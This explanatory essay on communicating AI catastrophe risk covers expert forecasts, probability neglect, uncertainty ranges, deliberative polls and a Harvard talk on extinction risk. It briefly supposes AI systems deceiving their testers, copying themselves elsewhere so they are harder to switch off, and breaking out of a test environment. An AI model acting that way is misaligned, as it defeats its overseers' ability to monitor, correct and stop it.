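No group has earned full deference on the overall probability of an AI catastrophe, but experts get feedback on parts of the question. A researcher who predicts that a model will deceive its testers, or that a safeguard will prevent the deception, can find out within days whether the prediction was right. It makes sense to rely on such researchers more for what current models do than for how governments would respond to a dangerous one.

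Experts' lack of feedback on AI catastrophes does not make the public's guesses as good as theirs, because the public has had no feedback either, and most people know less about the parts of the problem that researchers can test. Someone who dismisses all the forecasts still has to act on some estimate of the risk, even if that estimate is zero.

When experts disagree this much, a person who wants to defer to them has no single number to adopt. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the concerned group's estimate was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The average of the two is about 10%, but the geometric mean (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together), another common way to combine forecasts, is about 1.5%.

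People may also lean towards the higher estimate without noticing. Sunstein describes an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi in which government and industry gave conflicting accounts of a danger. People treated the more alarming account as more informative, whichever side it came from. A safer approach is to consider the whole range and ask whether a decision would change from one end to the other. A cheap safeguard may be worth having at 0.12%, whereas a worldwide ban on advanced AI would need a much stronger case.

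### How much concern fits a 4% risk?

Suppose a person thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid AI progress and accepts the forecasting panel's median estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe for 2100, which are 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. Her overall estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%, or 4%.

Combining median forecasts in this way is only illustrative, because medians from different questions need not belong to the same expert. Imagine a panel of three:

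| Expert (invented) | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if rapid | Risk if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2.8% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |

The medians of the first three columns are 25%, 10% and 2%, which again combine to 4%. But the median of the overall estimates is 2.8%, and none of the three experts believes the risk is 4%.

If the person nevertheless settles on 4%, she can still be very alarmed even though she thinks a catastrophe probably won't happen. A traveller who learned that a plane had a 4% chance of crashing would refuse to board, although it would probably land safely. The refusal wouldn't be probability neglect, because 4% is a very high risk of death for a single flight.

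The risk to any one person from AI is much lower, since it is spread over many years and the definition requires only a tenth of humanity to die. A 4% chance of losing a tenth of the population gives each person a risk of about 0.4%, or 1 in 250, if everyone is equally exposed. Spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100, this is about 1 in 18,500 a year. An American's risk of dying on the road is about 1 in 8,500 a year (40,000 deaths in a population of 340 million). A person who cares only about her own safety could therefore worry roughly half as much about AI as about traffic.

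A government has reason to be far more concerned than that comparison suggests. The deaths in an AI catastrophe would come close together and could leave survivors without working hospitals or food supplies, whereas road deaths happen separately and disrupt neither. The 0.4% is also a minimum, because a catastrophe might kill much more than a tenth of humanity.

Probability neglect can produce calm as easily as alarm. Sunstein uses "misfearing" to mean neglecting serious risks as well as fearing trivial ones. He describes a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after being told that their chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, or roughly two a day for 55 years, that chance adds up to 1%.

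People can make the same mistake about AI by considering one year at a time. A 4% risk by 2100, spread evenly, is only about 1 in 1,800 a year, which is easy to round down to zero every year. They can also make it by dismissing rapid progress as unlikely. In the example, rapid progress has only a 25% chance but accounts for 2.5 of the 4 percentage points of risk. Someone who considers only slow progress will put the risk at 2%, half of what her own beliefs imply.

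A person's level of worry is therefore weak evidence of whether she has taken probability into account. Better evidence is whether her worry changes when strong new evidence cuts the risk from 4% to 0.04%, or raises it to 40%, unless she mainly objects to companies imposing any such danger without consent.

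## What kinds of communication bring alarm closer to the evidence?

People can adjust their worry to the evidence only if they know what the evidence is. Communication about AI risk succeeds if people can afterwards say which risks are more likely than others, how certain the estimates are, and what would change them. A change in how alarmed people are is not in itself a success.

Suppose half the people in a town put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at zero and the other half put it at 10%, while the best available estimate is 5%. A briefing that brings everyone to 5% leaves the average unchanged, so a pollster who tracked only the average would conclude that the briefing had failed. A frightening advertisement that added five points to everyone's estimate would bring the first half to 5% but push the second half to 15%.

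People can also report high concern about AI risks without understanding them. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 people, mostly graduate students in computing. Respondents were much more concerned about risks that the questionnaire named, such as loss of privacy, than about products that carried those risks without naming them, such as a home assistant that learns its owner's habits. The comparison is loose, because a product also has benefits that may make it seem safer. Still, someone who worries about privacy may not notice when a product in their home threatens it.

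### Why facts alone often fail

Experts who want to correct the public usually begin by giving it the facts. *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes how organisations discover that this is not enough. Fischhoff presents this as a personal history that nobody had systematically documented.

In Fischhoff's account, experts at first think they only have to get the numbers right, so they say nothing in public. If the risk becomes controversial, people may take their silence for concealment. The experts then publish the numbers in roughly the form their models produced them. Readers who suspect bias adjust the estimates up or down, so two people can read the same 5% and believe 1% and 20%. Next the experts explain the numbers, compare the risk with others that people already accept, point out the benefits, and learn to treat people with respect. Finally, they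 make the public a partner in managing the risk. Fischhoff thought each step was necessary but none was sufficient, since treating people well doesn't correct a bad analysis.

Explaining everything does not work well either, because people can't tell which facts matter. Jon Merz, whose work Fischhoff describes, calculated how much each side effect of an operation on a neck artery would affect a rational patient's choice. Only a few of the many side effects made a practical difference, so doctors should make sure patients understand those few. Similarly, someone who gets a call from a tearful "daughter" asking for money needs to know that software can copy a voice and that they should hang up and ring her usual number, but doesn't need the national fraud figures.

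People following a public debate may want to know how a danger arises more than how large it is. Fischhoff and his colleagues developed the mental models method for this purpose. Researchers first draw a diagram of the factors that, according to science, create and control a hazard. They then interview members of the public, starting with open questions to avoid suggesting answers, and compare people's beliefs with the diagram. Finally, they write a text that fills gaps, corrects mistakes and reinforces what people already have right.

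In interviews about radon, for example, some people thought the gas would contaminate a house permanently, as they imagined radioactive waste would. People who believe this have little reason to test for radon, even after reading how many deaths it causes. It would help them to know that radon decays within days, so keeping it out solves the problem.

For loss of control over AI, the diagram might include what a system can do, which computers it can reach, whether its supervisors notice bad behaviour, and whether they can stop it. One interviewee might think an AI would have to hate people to harm them, and another that somebody could always unplug it. Telling them the probability of losing control would correct neither belief, so a better text would explain how a system could do damage while pursuing an ordinary task, and why it would be harder to switch off if it had copied itself elsewhere.

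The method compares people's beliefs with an expert diagram, which is easier to draw for fraud than for catastrophe. AI experts disagree about whether advanced AI will be a controllable tool or an agent with drives of its own, so an honest text would have to present both views. The method also shows only that a message addresses what people misunderstand, so researchers still have to test whether it improves readers' judgments.

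### Stating uncertainty

Scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. The table gives the average ratings.

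| Version | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure and verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

People noticed the uncertainty whether it was given as a range or in words, but only the verbal statement clearly reduced trust. When the researchers pooled their first four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. The verbal statement, "could be higher or lower", gives no limits, so readers may have imagined a much larger error than the range allowed.

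The fifth experiment used a live BBC News article in October 2019. Some of the 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not measurably reduce trust. The word "estimated" by itself had no clear effect on how uncertain readers thought the figure was.

These results support giving a central figure and a range for AI risks too, but the AI case is harder. The widest range van der Bles and her colleagues tested was 17,000 to 215,000, a factor of about 13, whereas the concerned experts and the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk differed by a factor of more than 160. The experiments also dealt with one agency's margin of error about present facts, whereas AI risk estimates are forecasts that experts dispute. In one experiment, halving or doubling the range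 made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Readers may therefore need to be told in words that the range of AI estimates is extremely wide.

### Telling people how far experts agree

Telling people that experts agree can correct their beliefs about what experts think without changing much else. In 2024 Bojana Večkalov and colleagues reported an experiment with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, some of whom read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message substantially reduced misperceptions of how much scientists agree. It only slightly strengthened people's own belief in climate change and did not directly increase their support for public action.

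A similar message about GM food might help, because many Americans underestimated how well scientists understood its health effects. Experts disagree about the size of the risk of AI catastrophe, so an accurate message would report that disagreement along with any narrower agreement. For example, most of Field's participants thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The climate experiment can't show how people would respond to such a mixed message. They might disregard experts altogether, or conclude that the truth lies halfway between the experts' views.

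### Comparing AI with familiar risks

Comparisons with familiar dangers can help people estimate small probabilities, but they are less useful for telling people which risks to accept. Fischhoff points out that people can reasonably accept a large risk for a large benefit and reject a small one that brings none. He also describes a guide to risk comparisons that Peter Sandman, Vincent Covello and Paul Slovic wrote for chemical plant managers. It warned repeatedly, in capital letters, that using its table for such comparisons could severely damage the user's credibility. His evidence that comparisons backfire comes mostly from the experience of people who have tried them, not from experiments.

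An AI company could truthfully compare a person's yearly risk from an AI catastrophe with their yearly risk from road accidents, without mentioning that people choose to drive.

Even without a comparison, wording can change how a risk looks. Suppose a safety rule would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. A supporter can truthfully say it halves the risk or prevents at least eight million expected deaths, while an opponent can just as truthfully say it changes the odds by one percentage point. Giving both the starting and the final risk lets readers work out the rest themselves.

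### What people think after deliberating

Deliberative polling gives people much more time than a leaflet does. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes it, organisers poll a representative sample, give participants balanced material, have them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. James Fishkin, who developed the method, and his colleagues have often found that participants learn more about the issue and change their opinions substantially. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion in such discussions to well-justified arguments rather than novel ones, which is encouraging because novel arguments may be poorly justified.

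The largest of the AI deliberations described here took place in October 2023, when 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share who thought AI had a positive impact rose in all four countries, for example from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States and from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain. In those two countries, the share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 percentage points. A single scale of alarm would not have shown that people became both more favourable to AI and more likely to accept a criticism of it.

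These figures compare participants before and after the event, so they may include changes that would have happened anyway. The organisers also surveyed 1,108 people who did not deliberate, but only 39% of those invited to the event took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. The participants may have been unusually interested in the subject. Meta also helped to run the event and chose the countries.

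A separate study by Sveinung Arnesen and four colleagues, summarised on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, did use a control group to measure the effect of deliberation. Participants who learned about concrete uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of it overall. But learning does not always reassure people, and the effect probably depends on which uses they learn about.

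Later events have mostly concerned how companies should design and use AI products. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to these if users had to approve the final action. Their caution therefore depended on a safeguard that engineers can build, which is more useful to know than how worried they were overall. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event at which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's rules for AI in areas such as housing and health care.

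None of these events addressed whether AI might cause a catastrophe. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, on how fast to develop the most advanced AI. Such an assembly could show what informed people would accept, but it would not inform everyone else. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes this objection to deliberative polls in general, arguing that they describe a hypothetical public rather than the actual one.

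### A talk about extinction

One public event addressed the risk of extinction directly. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After his 13-minute talk, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected beforehand, and then the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 gave matching answers before and after the event.

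The 89 respondents' average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. The table, based on *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, omits one person who had heard nothing about the arguments before.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
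|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The ten experts described themselves as experts on the arguments about existential risk, so they were not necessarily AI researchers. Only two changed their answers, too few to show that experts became less worried.

Soares wrote the study of his own talk with Kestin, and it had no control group. Some people may have raised their answers because they had just heard a speaker argue for a high number, even though the survey was anonymous. A stronger study would randomly assign people to hear Soares, a sceptic or a talk on another subject, and question them again a month later.

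Even that experiment would show only that the talk changed minds, not that it made anyone's estimate more accurate. A persuasive sceptic might have lowered the average by six points, and the two changes couldn't both make the estimates more accurate. The audience moved further from the much lower average that AI researchers gave on a similar question, but the researchers could be wrong, and the Harvard question assumed that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Before the event, people's estimates did not depend significantly on how well they knew the arguments. Afterwards, those who knew the arguments least gave higher estimates. They also gained the most confidence. Soares and Kestin interpret the link between higher estimates and higher confidence as a sign of genuine updating, but a one-sided, persuasive talk could produce the same pattern.

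People can move their estimates in the right direction and still become less accurate if they overshoot. The Brier score measures a forecast's error as (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose certain events happen 60% of the time. Someone who always answers 50% has an average error of 0.25. If a speaker persuades her to answer 80%, her average error rises to 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64, or 0.28. Researchers could test whether a talk on AI improves accuracy by asking the audience and a control group afterward to forecast dozens of events that will be settled within a year, such as reported losses from fraud or results of safety tests. Better scores would be much stronger evidence of learning than a rise in worry, though they would not prove that people were right about extinction.

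### Persuading and informing

Campaigners, unlike teachers, aim to move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would move people to demand AI regulation. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing which of four messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition, and which would make them least likely.

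In the test, messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, then weapons of mass destruction, with existential risk last overall. Appeals to consensus also did worse than descriptions of tangible risks. The test only compares messages with one another, so even the top-ranked message might not persuade anyone to sign anything, and messages about existential risk might still move some people. The test also predates Coxon's widely shared warning of September 2026, though viewing a post is not the same as taking political action.

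This result is compatible with the Harvard study. An hour of argument raised some people's estimates of extinction risk, while a national sample found a sentence about that risk a comparatively weak reason to act. Neither study measured whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

The most motivating message may not describe the most likely or most serious risk. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm, "regardless of how common they may be", while explaining that such stories lead people to overestimate how often the harm occurs. They also hope that laws passed in response to everyday harms, such as laws requiring safety tests and independent audits, will help prevent catastrophes. This may be good politics, and the everyday harms are real, but someone who supports safety tests only because they fear job losses may stop supporting them if those losses don't occur,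 even if the evidence about catastrophe has become more worrying.

A speaker can both persuade and inform by giving their real reasons and saying how likely the harm is. A useful check is whether they would still publish the message if it made people less alarmed or, for an AI company, more alarmed.

### False alarm and false reassurance

Too much alarm and too little can both kill people. The evacuation after the Fukushima accident killed far more people than the radiation did, while radon kills thousands of Americans every year and causes little public concern. Unjustified fear of AI could delay a useful medicine or keep people from using helpful tools, while unjustified calm could leave people open to fraud and governments unprepared for a serious accident.

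How likely a danger must be to justify a precaution depends on the cost of the precaution and the cost of the harm it would prevent. If a safety rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a $100 billion accident, it is worth having when the chance of the accident is above 1%. At 2%, it is worth having even though 98 times out of 100 the accident would not have happened without it. In those 98 cases, people may later call the warning a false alarm. That criticism is reasonable if the speaker predicted an accident, but much less so if the speaker gave a 2% chance and explained why that was enough to justify the rule.

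False reassurance about AI catastrophe could be a worse error than false alarm, because a government can lift an unnecessary restriction but can't reverse extinction. This is a reason to accept some false alarms, especially about cheap and temporary precautions. It doesn't justify exaggeration, which can make people less likely to believe the speaker's next warning.

### What each group can do

Pollsters can inform people before asking for their opinions. In August 2025 the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents about the benefits of AI and concerns about it, including the concern that criminals or enemies might use it to take down energy grids. Such a briefing can also sway respondents' answers, so critics and supporters of AI should both check the text, and the pollster should publish it with the results. Pollsters could also ask what evidence would make respondents more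 or less worried.

Journalists can name the event, the deadline and the group whose estimate they report. "Experts fear AI could wipe out humanity" contains none of these. Journalists could inform readers better by writing that in one project, worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while sceptics put it at 0.12%. Van der Bles says in the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* that uncertain numbers often "get reported as absolutes", which may leave people feeling misled.

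Scientists can state in advance what would change their estimates, so the public can see whether they revise them as promised. They can also test their explanations on members of the public before publishing them. Fischhoff warns that even expensive messages may fail without competent evaluation.

AI companies know about many problems before anyone else does. If a model breaks out of a test environment and outsiders reveal it first, the company's silence will make its later reassurances harder to believe, even if the incident did no harm. Companies can report such incidents promptly and say what they still don't know. They can also consult the public while the answers can still affect a decision. Fischhoff thought the best realistic result of this was "fewer, but better conflicts" about risk.
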